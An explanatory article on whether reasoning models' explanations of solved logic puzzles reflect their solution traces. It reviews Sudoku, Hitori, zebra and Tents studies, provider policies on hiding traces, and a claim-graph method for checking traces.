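# Do reasoning models explain the logic puzzles they solve by the moves they made?

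## What is compared when a model explains a puzzle it has solved?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long working text before it gives an answer. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 are early examples. Given a Sudoku, such a model first writes out many attempts, checks and reversals, then the completed grid. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models*, counted an average of about 12,900 tokens (words or parts of words) per puzzle for OpenAI's GPT-5 across 21 kinds of grid puzzle. Few people will read all that. Users are more likely to ask the model why a certain digit goes in a certain cell, and it will write a reason.

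The reason a model gives for its answer may not describe how it solved the puzzle. A puzzle can often be solved in several ways, so a sound explanation can describe steps the model never took. If the model guessed, an accurate report of the guess may not justify the answer. Anyone who tests such explanations therefore has to decide whether to compare them with the puzzle, the text the model wrote while solving it, or the computation that produced the answer.

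There is little direct evidence from puzzles. In the best-known study, *Explaining Puzzle Solutions in Natural Language* (2025), Maiya, Alghamdi and colleagues had people grade a model's Sudoku explanations in a survey, but did not compare the explanations with the model's working. Much of the remaining evidence comes from other tasks.

### What the model writes, and when

Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, write the output of a model M on a prompt x as

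M(x) = (T, G, y)

T is the working text, a series of steps that researchers often call the trace. At the answer stage, the model gives its final answer y, which for a puzzle is the completed grid, and may also write an explanation G.

In this scheme the explanation, G, comes before the answer, y, so it can still affect the answer. On multiple-choice questions, Xiong and colleagues found that models often add reasoning in G that the trace lacks. If a model instead prints the grid first and its reasons underneath, those reasons cannot have helped it fill in the grid.

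Whether an outsider can see T depends on the provider. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) describes models that separate the trace from the answer with a pair of special markers. DeepSeek's developer guide, *Thinking Mode*, describes a reply with the trace in one field and the answer in another. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* guide says the company does not expose the raw text and offers a summary instead. This is an obstacle because, if an explanation differs from the summary, either one could have departed from the trace.

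Timing also matters. When a model explains its grid in the same reply, the trace is still part of the text it works from, but when the user asks about the grid later, the trace is usually gone. DeepSeek's interface ignores the trace from earlier turns unless the model was calling outside tools. OpenAI's guide likewise shows reasoning tokens being dropped between the steps of a conversation. Even for OpenAI's open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells developers to drop the trace once the model has given its final message. The model then has to work out a reason afresh from the puzzle, the finished grid, any explanation already given and the new question. That reason may resemble the trace simply because the puzzle offers a limited number of easy ways to place a digit.

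An explanation in the same reply is also selective. *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) used a scheme from education to sort the steps in traces and final written solutions by the kind of thinking involved. Evaluating steps made up 18.8% of the traces but only 5.4% of the written solutions. These figures pool all the models in the study and are not specific to logic puzzles. The paper calls this compression expected, which seems fair, since readers don't usually want every abandoned attempt. But if an explanation had to reproduce the whole trace, almost every explanation would fail, so a researcher has to decide which omissions count against an explanation.

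### Three puzzles

A 6×6 **Sudoku** starts with some digits in place. The solver fills the other cells so that every row, column and 2×3 box contains each digit from 1 to 6 once.

Hitori starts with a grid of numbers, and the solver shades some of the squares. *Explaining Hitori Puzzles* (Pacheco, Somenzi and colleagues, 2025) gives three rules. No number may appear unshaded more than once in a row or column. Shaded squares may touch at a corner but may not share an edge. The unshaded squares must form one region, connected edge to edge. A common pattern is the sandwich, a square with the same number on both sides. The middle square must stay unshaded because shading it would force both neighbours to stay unshaded, leaving the same number unshaded twice in that row or column.

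*From Natural Language to Exact Cover* (2026) defines a **zebra puzzle**, or logic-grid puzzle, as one that asks for the one-to-one matching between categories determined by a list of clues. *ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example with three houses, each with its own occupant, drink and hobby. The rules alone allow 216 arrangements, and six clues reduce these to one. According to the clues, the cook lives directly left of the milk drinker, and the milk drinker is not in house 2. Milk can't be in house 1, because no house lies to the left of it, so milk belongs in house 3. This deduction is one move, meaning a value placed or excluded together with the reason for it.

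### Why puzzles suit the test

The rules of these puzzles are complete, so checking an explanation doesn't require outside knowledge or a judgement about what counts as a good reason. Both are hard to avoid when a model explains a medical or legal decision.

A properly made puzzle also has exactly one solution. Maiya and colleagues generated 2,293 Sudokus with Z3, a program that checks whether a set of logical constraints can all be true at once. They removed digits from each grid until removing any more would have allowed a second solution. Lin and colleagues did much the same with the clues of their zebra puzzles. *Solving Logic Grid Puzzles with an Algorithm that Imitates Human Behavior* (2019) had to discard seven published puzzles because their clues left more than one solution. Six of the puzzles it kept had a single solution only if the solver also used information from the opening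 story. When a puzzle has two solutions, the rules do not determine the values on which they differ, so any explanation that claims to derive one of those values must contain a mistake or a gap.

A program can also check claims about the grid one at a time. In Berdoz and colleagues' Sudoku examples, the truth of "The cell at row 3 and column 4 is 9" depends only on the full solution, whereas the truth of "There is already a 4 in column 5" depends on which cells have been filled in so far. For zebra puzzles, *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) uses a solver to tell whether a deduction is valid or contradictory, and whether it adds anything to what the model has already established.

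A Sudoku checker can check claims about the grid, but it can't check a statement like "I looked at the column first," which is a claim about the model.

### Four questions that people run together

Is the answer right? This needs only the finished grid and the solution.

An explanation is sound if, compared with the puzzle, its reasons are true and imply the moves. Changing a single word can break that implication. In an example from Pacheco and colleagues, a language model explains why a square between two matching neighbours must stay unshaded by writing that shading it "would allow" those neighbours to stay unshaded. Allowing that breaks no rule, so the stated reason doesn't imply the move. The valid reason is that shading the square would *force* both neighbours to stay unshaded.

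An explanation matches the trace if it gives the same moves and reasons in the same order. An explanation that repeats a mistake from the trace still matches it, because this comparison doesn't test whether the reasoning is sound.

A model's explanation can be compared with what caused its answer. Researchers call the explanation faithful if it reports that cause, or causally faithful when they want to distinguish this from a mere match between texts. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) gives the usual definition, in which a faithful explanation accurately reflects the model's decision process, while a plausible one merely sounds reasonable to people.

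A good result on one of the four questions does not guarantee a good result on the others. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) studied grade-school maths using synthetic data, a fixed trace format and a formal check, conditions under which correct answers should have come with valid traces. A correct answer still did not reliably mean the trace was valid, and the gap widened on problems harder than those in training. The paper notes that its experiments do not measure whether the trace records the computation behind the answer. Conversely, *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model can get the answer wrong and faithfully report the reasoning that led to it. It also cites studies in which people found explanations persuasive even when the model's prediction was incorrect. This is a problem for anyone who grades explanations by reading them, because the plausibility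 of an explanation does not settle any of the four questions.

### One cell, four explanations

Take this invented Sudoku, which has one solution. Dots mark empty cells, and the question mark is the cell to explain.

```
          c1 c2 c3   c4 c5 c6
row 1      3  .  .    .  .  4
row 2      .  2  ?    .  .  1

row 3      .  .  3    2  4  .
row 4      .  .  6    5  1  .

row 5      1  .  5    .  .  .
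row 6      4  6  .    .  .  .
```

The missing digit is 4. Suppose the model's trace finds it by checking where a 4 can go in the top-left box. Row 1 already has a 4, which excludes the upper half of the box. Column 1 also has a 4, and the box's middle cell in row 2 holds a 2, so only the cell with the question mark remains. Sudoku players call this basic technique a hidden single, and 73.4% of the puzzles that Maiya and colleagues generated can be solved using only hidden singles in boxes.

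Here are four explanations the model might then write for the same correct digit.

| Explanation | True of this grid? | Implies the 4? | Same reason as the trace? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "In the top-left box, row 1 and column 1 are closed to 4, and the middle cell of row 2 holds a 2. Only this cell is left." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Row 2 has 1 and 2. Column 3 has 3, 5 and 6. Only 4 can go here." | Yes | Yes | No |
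| "Row 2 already has 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6, so its missing digit is 4." | No | It would, if true | No |
| "Every row, column and box must contain each digit once, so this cell is 4." | Yes | No | No |

A test that scores only the digit gives all four full marks.

The explanation from row 2 and column 3 is a valid proof, and a learner may even find it easier to follow than the trace. But it is misleading as evidence of how the model found the 4, because it starts from the cell and eliminates digits, whereas the trace started from the digit and eliminated cells. A model also may not have one characteristic route for its explanations to describe. Berdoz and colleagues show two traces in which the same model, Qwen3 235B, solves the same Tents puzzle (a different kind of logic puzzle), once through a focused chain of deductions and once through diffuse exploration.

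The claim that row 2 already has five digits is false, because the row has only 1 and 2 at this point. But the completed row does contain all five, so a checker that looked only at the solution would accept the claim. The claim could also become true later, if the model left this cell until last. A checker therefore needs the state of the grid that the explanation refers to, which explanations often won't specify.

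Reciting the rules is a different failure, a lack of relevance. Everything before "so" is true, but it contains nothing specific to this cell and would support a 5 there just as well. A sound deduction can also be irrelevant. In the same grid, row 4 has 1, 5 and 6, and column 1 has 3 and 4, so the cell at row 4, column 1 must be 2. This deduction is correct and adds a new digit to the grid, but it doesn't explain why there is a 4 in row 2.

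The table has no column for what caused the answer, because reading the explanations can't reveal it. Even the explanation that matches the trace only repeats what the model wrote down, and those written steps may not be what produced the 4. *State over Tokens* (2025) collects evidence that such text can omit factors that affected the answer. Nobody can observe the decision process directly, so researchers rely on proxies, which, according to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), rest on different assumptions and can reach different conclusions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. It gave models' explanations to other models, which had to predict the first models' behaviour, and the explanations from every model tested improved the predictions. For the best performers, they corrected roughly a third of the wrong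 predictions. However, an explanation can pass this test without listing the moves in a particular solution.

In the remaining case, the model guesses. Suppose the trace read "try 4, nothing clashes, keep it", and the explanation repeated this. The explanation would match the trace, but the absence of a clash proves little, because several digits may fit a cell for the moment without being right. Completing a valid grid would later confirm the 4, given that the puzzle has only one solution, but it would not show why the other digits fail.

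A model's trace can contain a correct answer that its written steps don't support. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) asked models to count items in a list, a much simpler task than a logic puzzle. One model stopped its tally at 93 and wrote "I'll settle on 198 as my count." The list did have 198 items. An explanation that repeated that sentence would match the trace and give the right number, but it would give no reason to believe that number.

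## What did the 6×6 Sudoku study find?

In a study released in May 2025, Maiya and colleagues, five researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder, tested whether five language models could solve small Sudokus and explain the steps. Only OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, solved more than a few, getting 59 out of 100 right. Three people graded its explanations of 20 puzzles, and they almost never gave a clear "Yes" when asked whether the explanation justified the solution.

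Readers gave the explanations poor grades, but the sample was small and mixed correct and incorrect solutions. The grades also can't show whether o1-preview described what it had actually done.

### The puzzles

To make a puzzle, the team's program tried random grids with 11 digits filled in until Z3 could complete one. It then removed digits from the completed grid in random order. Before removing a 5, for example, it replaced the condition "this cell is 5" with "this cell is not 5" and used Z3 to look for a solution. If there was none, the other digits already forced the 5, so the program could remove it.

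A 6×6 puzzle needs at least 8 starting digits. The team's puzzles are fairly sparse, with about 96% having between 9 and 11. The team compared them with an online collection of 323,231 symmetrical puzzles. Nearly 89% of those have 10 or 12 starting digits, partly because most of them include digits the solver doesn't need.

Sparse puzzles aren't necessarily hard. The team measured difficulty with the Explainer Rating, which scores a puzzle by the most advanced technique it requires.

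| Level | Rating | What the solver needs | Share of the 2,293 puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1.0–1.2 | Hidden singles in boxes | 73.4% |
| Medium | 1.5 | Hidden singles in rows or columns | 20.1% |
| Hard | 1.7–2.5 | More complex deductions, but no written candidates | 1.6% |
| Fiendish | 2.6–6.0 | Written candidates and advanced techniques | 3.4% |
| Diabolical | 6.2 and above | Forcing chains | 1.5% |

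Candidates are the digits still possible in a cell. In a forcing chain, the solver assumes a cell holds a certain digit and follows the consequences through other cells.

Two of the authors checked the scale by solving 20 puzzles and rating the difficulty of each from 1 to 5. The rank correlation between their average rating and the Explainer Rating was 0.87, where 1 would mean both put the puzzles in the same order. The correlation between the two authors' ratings was slightly lower, at 0.80. So the scale seems to track what people find hard, at least for these two.

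### 59% or 65%?

The other four models were open-weight: Llama-3.1-70B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. The team ran them on all 2,293 puzzles. Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-2-9B each solved one puzzle (0.04%), and the other two solved none.

The models' scores for individual cells look better, and Gemma-2-9B got about 50% right. But these scores seem to include the starting digits. If so, a model could get at least 22% on any of the puzzles, and usually 25% or more, just by copying those digits. Mistral-7B averaged 21.96%, so it must often have changed or dropped some of them.

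Because access to o1-preview was limited, the team could test it on only 100 randomly chosen puzzles. It solved 59 and got 83.5% of the cells right.

The 65% figure comes from the separate set of 20 puzzles that the team used for the explanations, of which o1-preview solved 13. The team did not give o1-preview most of the 2,293 puzzles in the dataset, but the paper's introduction describes that dataset and then claims that OpenAI's model can solve 65% "of them". Morris (2025) repeated the mistake in a press article, *AI Can Do a Lot—but Still Seems Totally Stumped by Sudoku*, writing that the researchers gave the models 2,300 puzzles and that o1 solved only 65 percent.

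The results by difficulty have a similar problem. The main text reports that o1-preview solved 100% of Easy and Medium puzzles and 40% of Diabolical ones, but an appendix shows that these figures cover only the 20 surveyed puzzles. The 100% can't be true of the whole dataset. About 93 or 94 puzzles in a random hundred would be Easy or Medium, so a model that solved all of those would score above 90. Since o1-preview scored 59, it must have failed about 34 Easy or Medium puzzles, and possibly more.

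Maiya and colleagues don't discuss this mismatch. Luck could explain it if the 20 puzzles included only a few easy ones. The team deliberately chose puzzles with a more balanced spread of difficulty than the full dataset, but the figure that should show the spread is missing from the paper. The 40% result requires at least five Diabolical puzzles, so they made up at least a quarter of the survey, compared with 1.5% of the dataset. Puzzles that need forcing chains are harder to explain, so the survey may make o1-preview's explanations look worse than they would on ordinary puzzles.

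### The survey

Two of the three evaluators independently read each of the 20 explanations. They recorded whether the final grid was correct, commented on the explanation as a whole, and answered "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" on three points:

- Justification: does the explanation justify the solution?
- Clarity: is it detailed and easy to follow?
- Educational value: does it help the reader understand how to solve Sudokus?

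This gave 40 ratings for each question and 120 in total. The paper reports them as percentages, which can hide how few there were. For example, 5% of the ratings on justification were "yes", which is two ratings.

| Question | Yes | Maybe | No | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justification | 2 (5%) | 21 (52.5%) | 17 (42.5%) | 0.6 |
| Clarity | 3 (7.5%) | 13 (32.5%) | 24 (60%) | 0.4 |
| Educational value | 1 (2.5%) | 21 (52.5%) | 18 (45%) | 0.6 |

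Weighted kappa measures how much two graders agree beyond chance, counting a Yes against a No as a larger disagreement than a Yes against a Maybe. The researchers describe their values as moderate to good agreement.

The survey had only two Yes ratings for justification, so at most one of the 20 explanations got a Yes from both of its readers on whether it justified the solution. No explanation got two Yes ratings for educational value, because the survey had only one.

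When asked about justification, evaluators most often answered Maybe, which the paper doesn't define. The example puzzle in its appendix has 9 starting digits, which leaves 27 to explain. An evaluator could reasonably answer Maybe if the model gave good reasons for 20 of those digits and none for the other 7. Maybe could also mean that the evaluator couldn't follow the argument well enough to decide. Only 2 of the 40 ratings were Yes, but the number indicating at least some justification rises to 23 if Maybe counts as partial justification.

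In their comments, the evaluators complained that the explanations didn't progress systematically, failed to justify moves, misused basic terms and described the path to the solution badly. The paper doesn't count these complaints or print any of the explanations, so readers can't judge for themselves.

Morris quotes Ashutosh Trivedi, a co-author, describing one kind of error. Some explanations ruled out a 2 because the row supposedly already had one, when it didn't. This is the simplest kind of unsound reason, but the survey had no separate question about false statements, so there is no way to know how many of the 20 explanations contained one. Pacheco and colleagues, who included three of the same authors, did rate false statements separately in a later study of Hitori.

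### Seven of the solutions were wrong

o1-preview solved 13 of the 20 puzzles, so seven of the explanations were for wrong grids. In a puzzle with only one solution, no sound argument can lead to a wrong digit. A careful evaluator could hardly have answered Yes on justification for those seven, however well the model wrote.

These seven puzzles account for 14 of the 40 ratings on each question. The researchers don't report separate ratings for right and wrong solutions, but the totals limit what those ratings could be.

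If the evaluators answered No on justification for all 14, the 26 ratings of correct solutions would be 2 Yes, 21 Maybe and 3 No. That would suggest that o1-preview usually gave a partial justification when it solved the puzzle. If they answered Maybe for all 14, the ratings of correct solutions would be much worse, with 2 Yes, 7 Maybe and 17 No.

So the share of No ratings for correct solutions could be anywhere from about 12% to 65%, and the share of Yes ratings could be at most 2 in 26, or about 8%. Even for the puzzles it solved, then, o1-preview rarely gave a full justification. The exact share of those puzzles for which its justification failed completely is unknown.

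The clarity ratings are a little more informative, because even if all 14 ratings of wrong grids were No, at least 10 of the 26 ratings of correct grids must also have been No. *AI Sucks at Sudoku, but Its Explanations Are Even Worse*, Reed's article for the technology site CNET, reports that the explanations fell short even for correctly solved puzzles. This fits the totals, but the article doesn't give figures for the correct solutions either.

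Twenty puzzles is also a small number. If the two Yes ratings for justification belonged to different explanations, 2 out of 20 explanations satisfied at least one reader. A standard 95% interval around that result runs from about 1% to 32%, and it is only a rough guide because the team picked the puzzles to cover a range of difficulty. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment was small, but argue that it was enough because the results were consistently poor across puzzles of varying difficulty. It does seem enough to conclude that o1-preview usually failed to satisfy these readers, but not to treat 5% as an estimate of how often the model can justify a solution.

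The abstract goes further, claiming that none of the five models can explain the solution process in a way that reflects strategic reasoning. But the survey covered only o1-preview's explanations. The other four models solved almost no puzzles, so they had few correct solutions to explain, and the paper reports no ratings of their explanations.

### Did the explanations match the trace?

The survey doesn't show whether o1-preview explained its solutions by the moves it made. The evaluators judged whether an explanation justified the solution, was clear and taught them something, and they could do all of that without knowing how o1-preview had reached its answer. They also had no way to check, because the team used o1-preview through OpenAI's user interface and OpenAI hid the model's raw reasoning trace from users.

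An accurate explanation can still get a low rating. Reed gave ChatGPT a sample prompt from the paper and watched it repeatedly announce a final answer, find that the answer didn't work and correct it, until it eventually solved the puzzle by trial and error. The evaluators would probably have given a faithful description of a process like that a No for clarity and educational value.

The researchers nevertheless write about o1's "inability to provide consistent, faithful explanations for its reasoning process". Part of the trouble is that "faithful" has more than one meaning here. In Reed's article, co-author Maria Pacheco asks whether explanations are "faithful to what the actual steps need to be to solve the thing". That is close to soundness, and the justification ratings have some bearing on it. In the same article, Trivedi wants explanations that reflect why the AI made its decision.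 That is causal faithfulness, which a reader's opinion of the explanation can't establish.

The survey is coarse even as a test of soundness, because each evaluator gave one justification rating to an explanation that had to cover about 25 digits or more. The rating doesn't show which moves had good reasons, which had false ones and which had none.

### What did the researchers ask for?

The prompt in the appendix tells the model to use logical reasoning, write no code and "only provide the final grid", an instruction it repeats at the end. The paper never gives the wording the team used to request an explanation.

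Without this wording, a low score is hard to interpret. A loose summary would be a natural reply if the team asked how the model had solved the puzzle, but a clear failure if they asked for a reason for every digit. The paper also doesn't make clear whether the request came with the puzzle or after the model had returned its grid. If it came after, o1-preview may no longer have had access to its trace.

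It is also slightly unclear what temperature o1-preview ran at. The team reports running every model at temperature 0, which makes the output as repeatable as possible. But it ran o1-preview, unlike the other models, through a chat interface, and chat interfaces don't normally let users choose the temperature. A second attempt with the same 20 puzzles might have produced different explanations.

### Who were the evaluators?

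The three evaluators, described as experts in the paper, were a faculty member and two graduate students at the researchers' university, all connected to the project. According to the paper's appendix, their experience with Sudoku varied, but all of them understood the rules and had solved puzzles at different levels of difficulty.

People who work on a project may have expectations about its results, and the paper doesn't describe any step to guard against this. The agreement between evaluators is some evidence that the ratings weren't arbitrary, but colleagues can also agree because they share high standards or a low opinion of a model.

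A bigger weakness is that the evaluators had nothing to compare the explanations with. The paper reports that human solvers got all 100 puzzles right, but it includes no ratings of human explanations. People often skip steps when they explain a Sudoku, and a strict evaluator might answer Maybe to many of their explanations too. The researchers could have mixed in some explanations by people, or by a Sudoku program that lists its deductions, without telling the evaluators which were which. That would have made 2 Yes ratings out of 40 much easier to interpret.

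### Has anyone repeated the study with newer models?

No published study seems to have repeated the survey with a model from 2025 or 2026. o1-preview is now several generations old, so its results shouldn't stand in for those of current models. Solving has improved. In *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026), three leading models solved none of 200 hard Sudokus in April 2026, while GPT-6 Astra solved 68% of a set of 50 that October. The 2025 ratings can't show whether explanations have improved as much.

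The closest thing to a replication is the Boulder group's informal testing, which Reed describes. The researchers tried GPT-5 and a model named in the article as "o4", probably o4-mini. They called GPT-5 a "significant step forward" but still found it weak at solving Sudokus and bad at explaining its solutions. One conversation with "o4" ended in a weather forecast. The group told Reed that its original conclusions were "essentially unchanged", and that models had improved at solving puzzles but not yet at giving trustworthy step-by-step explanations. The article doesn't give the number of puzzles, the ratings or the prompts, so this is informed opinion rather than measurement.

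Other researchers have studied related but different questions. *AdaC-GRPO* (2026) studies visual Sudokus, where the model works from a picture of the puzzle. Its error analysis covers what models write while solving, not the explanations they give for a finished grid. One of its examples shows why a model's assurances need checking. Gemini 2.5 Pro reported that every row, column and box had unique values, but column 6 of its grid had two 2s.

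*Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* (2026) addresses faithfulness more closely, but in chess. It uses 200 endgame puzzles and asks models for a brief explanation, a calculation or a teaching explanation. For each reply, the researchers record the explanation, whether the move is legal, whether it matches the reference solution and how a chess engine rates it. A Sudoku study could also vary the kind of explanation it asks for, which would help to show how much of o1-preview's poor results came from the request.

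A program could catch some of the errors the Boulder group found, without human graders. In one of the group's informal tests, GPT-5's explanation described placing a digit that was already in the puzzle at the start. Comparing the claimed move with the starting grid would reveal this error.

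## How is a solution trace turned into moves that can be checked?

The graders in the Boulder survey never saw o1-preview's trace. A researcher who has a trace must still break it into separate moves before comparing an explanation with it. The trace is thousands of words of free text, and a single sentence may contain several claims about the grid, a guess, or nothing about the puzzle.

### Who can see the trace?

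Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its whole trace. This includes OpenAI's gpt-oss models, whose raw traces OpenAI describes as meant for analysis and safety research. For the models it hosts, OpenAI hides the raw trace and provides a summary only if the developer asks for one. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* gives safety as the reason for hiding the raw trace.

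Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a similar policy. It says that the thinking text users see is always a summary, and that many of its models return no thinking text unless the developer changes a setting. Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking* lists Claude Mythos Preview as one of these models. Access used to be wider. Anthropic said in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 3.7 returned its full thinking, and that developers who needed the same from Claude 4 models had to contact its sales team.

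A summary is a poor substitute for the trace. A different model writes Anthropic's summaries, so if one contains a false reason for placing a Sudoku digit, either model could have made the mistake. OpenAI's summariser also blocks harmful content, so it can leave things out for reasons unrelated to the puzzle, and a move missing from the summary may still be in the trace. A researcher cannot rely on a summary to count abandoned attempts or find the first mistake.

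Developers can tell how long the hidden text is. OpenAI reports the number of reasoning tokens with each reply. Anthropic charged for the full thinking and warned that the bill would not match the visible text. It also noted that the first few lines of the visible text were more detailed than the rest, so a summary may cover a puzzle's opening moves better than its later ones.

These policies limit which models' traces researchers can study. Berdoz and colleagues at ETH Zurich tested GPT-5 on their puzzles but analysed traces only from the open models Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.

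### An earlier method: checking whole attempts

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) used a simpler method to check traces. They worked mainly with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek models because those models' traces were available. One of their four puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one.

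The researchers searched Claude's traces for candidate solutions and ran each one through a simulator. They recorded where in the trace each candidate appeared, whether it worked and, if not, which move failed. With one to four disks, candidates became less accurate as the trace went on, because Claude often found a correct solution early and then tried wrong ones. With five to seven disks, later candidates were slightly more accurate. With eight or more, almost none were correct.

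A simulator can check the moves in a Tower of Hanoi solution because it tracks where the disks are, and each move is either legal or illegal in that position. But this method checks only the moves the model proposed. In a Sudoku, a digit can be correct even though the model's reason for it is false, so a checker has to extract the reasons too.

### From sentences to claims

Berdoz and colleagues do extract reasons. They demonstrate their method on Tents, a puzzle on a grid with trees. The solver places a tent directly beside each tree. Tents may not touch, even at a corner, and a number next to each row and column shows how many tents it contains.

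The method first splits the trace into sentences and groups them into chunks short enough for a language model to process. A model also determines whether the trace counts rows and columns from 0 or from 1. A mistake here would shift every cell in the trace by one.

The next step is to find the atomic claims, which are single statements about the puzzle written in a fixed form. For Tents there are eight kinds, such as "there is a tent in this cell", "this row holds two tents" and "the tent for this tree can only go in these cells". A program picks out standard phrasings, and GPT-5.2 repairs and completes the results. Separately, GPT-5.2 searches the text for claims from scratch. After the two lists are merged, GPT-5.2 goes through the claims in batches of 200 and discards any that no sentence supports.

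Each claim is recorded with the sentence it came from and a label: "stated" if the puzzle gives it, "derived" if the model concluded it, or "tentative" if the model only supposed it. Claims that depend on a supposition also get a branch number that separates them from the main line of reasoning.

Under its instructions, the extractor must not do any solving of its own. For example, if the trace includes the statement that a row holds no tents, the extractor must not add that each cell in the row is empty unless that is also in the trace.

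### Checking the claims

A puzzle program then checks the claims. It compares placements with the solution and statements about clues with the starting grid. If the model supposes that a cell holds a tent and then reaches a contradiction, the program doesn't count the supposition as an error, since the model was using it to rule the tent out.

The program skips claims that depend on how much of the grid the model has filled in so far, because the researchers found that tracking each partial solution was too unreliable. These claims averaged less than 15% of the total for every model and Tents grid size tested. Skipping them would probably be a more serious problem for Sudoku, where the error Trivedi described was a false claim of this kind, "this row already has a 2".

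This check also doesn't show that the model had a good reason for a claim, because a correct guess would match the solution too.

### Linking premises to conclusions

To recover the reasons, GPT-5-mini goes through the claims in order, skipping tentative ones. For each claim, it is given the trace up to that point and the claims already extracted. It may then name one rule, such as "tents can't touch", and the earlier claims that rule was applied to in the trace. If the reasoning uses a premise that isn't among those claims, GPT-5-mini inserts a placeholder. If no rule fits, the claim counts as stated.

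The result is a graph G = (V, E). Each vertex in V is a pair (c, i), meaning that sentence i asserts claim c. Each edge in E runs from a premise to a conclusion, or from a claim to a later repetition of it. Premises always come before their conclusions in the text, so the graph has no cycles.

Berdoz and colleagues write C* for the smallest set of claims that states the whole solution, which in Tents means the positions of the tents. V\*sol is the set of vertices where those claims first appear. The solution subgraph contains these vertices and everything that leads to them:

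V_sol = V\*sol ∪ {v : a path runs from v to some vertex in V\*sol}

The verification subgraph contains the same solution claims, whatever the model later derives from them, and any further premises used in those derivations. Claims in neither subgraph are exploration that the model didn't use.

### Computing η on a small graph

Take an invented 3×3 Tents puzzle with one tree, in the centre. The top and middle rows hold no tents and the bottom row holds one. The left and right columns hold none and the middle column holds one. Suppose a trace contains these eight claims:

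| Claim | Follows from | Part of the graph | Share of flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The centre cell has a tree. | – | Solution | 1/13 |
| 2. The top row holds no tents. | – | Solution | 1/13 |
| 3. The middle row holds no tents. | – | Solution | 1/13 |
| 4. The tent is directly below the tree. | 1, 2, 3 | Solution and verification | 3/13 |
| 5. The right column holds no tents. | – | Unused | 1/13 |
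| 6. The bottom-right corner has no tent. | 5 | Unused | 1/13 |
| 7. The bottom row holds one tent. | – | Verification | 1/13 |
| 8. The bottom row has no tents left to place. | 4, 7 | Verification | 4/13 |

Half of the claims belong to the solution subgraph. The last column is needed to compute η, the team's measure of reasoning efficiency, which treats the argument as a flow through the graph. One unit of flow starts divided equally among the claims with no premises. Each claim passes its flow in equal parts to the claims it supports, and flow that reaches a claim that supports no others leaves the graph.

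Five claims here have no premises, so each starts with 1/5. Claim 4 collects 3/5 from its three premises and claim 6 collects 1/5. Claim 8 gets 3/5 from claim 4 and 1/5 from claim 7, making 4/5. The amounts for all eight claims add up to 13/5, and dividing each by this total gives the shares in the table. If p(v) is the share of claim v, the entropy of the flow is

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

Entropy is low when a few claims carry most of the flow and highest when all carry the same amount. The efficiency is

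η = (log|V| − H) / (log|V| − log|C\*|)

where |V| is the number of claims in the graph and |C\*| the number in the solution. Using logarithms to base 2, log|V| is 3 for eight claims, log|C\*| is 0 for a single tent, and H is about 2.72. So η is (3 − 2.72) / 3, or about 0.09.

If the trace contained only claims 1 to 4, η would be about 0.10. Adding the unused claims 5 and 6 lowers it to 0.07, as the researchers intended. But adding the check in claims 7 and 8 raises it to 0.09, because much of the flow collects in claim 8.

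A straight chain, in which each claim follows only from the one before, scores even worse. All its claims carry the same flow, so H equals log|V|, and η is 0 if the trace has more claims than the solution. This is awkward because Berdoz and colleagues associate low entropy with reasoning along a single path. The formula also uses only the size of C\*, so η doesn't show whether the flow collects in the solution or elsewhere. η measures how far the argument converges, and it would be a mistake to use it to grade a single trace.

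η is more informative across many traces. The researchers computed it for 85 traces in which the three open models had solved a Tents puzzle. It correlated at 0.55 with the share of claims that supported the solution and at 0.33 with the share that were true. Its correlation with trace length was close to zero.

### What the method found

The full benchmark has 21 kinds of puzzle, with five puzzles of each kind at each of four levels, or 105 puzzles per level. The percentages below are the share of puzzles each model solved.

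| Model | Trivial | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.8% | 69.5% | 58.1% | 5.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.1% | 53.3% | 44.8% | 0% |
| Kimi K2 | 77.1% | 56.2% | 41.0% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 69.5% | 44.8% | 21.0% | 0% |

GPT-5's 5.7% amounts to six puzzles, four of them Sudokus. The model averaged about 4,200 tokens on trivial puzzles and 19,900 on hard ones, so longer traces didn't prevent the collapse. Berdoz and colleagues suggest that more computation alone won't fix this.

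The results for individual puzzles make that less certain. Kimi K2 averaged exactly 65,536 tokens on several kinds of hard puzzle, which suggests every attempt ran into a length limit. Some failures may also have had little to do with logic. None of the four models solved an "easy" Sudoku, although GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3.2 solved all five "normal" ones. All four also failed every trivial example of a puzzle called Rect, which has a grid of only two cells. The models may have misunderstood how the benchmark represented these grids or the answer format it required.

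The trace analysis covers far less than the benchmark, only Tents puzzles from 4×4 to 7×7. As part of it, the researchers compared 10 failed traces with 35 correct ones for grids of the same sizes:

| Average per trace | Correct | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Number of claims | 168 | 256 |
| Share of checked claims that were true | 90% | 78% |
| Share of claims supporting the solution | 43% | 33% |
| η | 0.127 | 0.055 |

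Even in the correct traces, more than half of the claims didn't lead to the solution, and about a tenth of the checked claims were false. An explanation that gave only the true claims leading to the solution would therefore be much tidier than the trace. In longer traces, a larger share of the claims were for verification.

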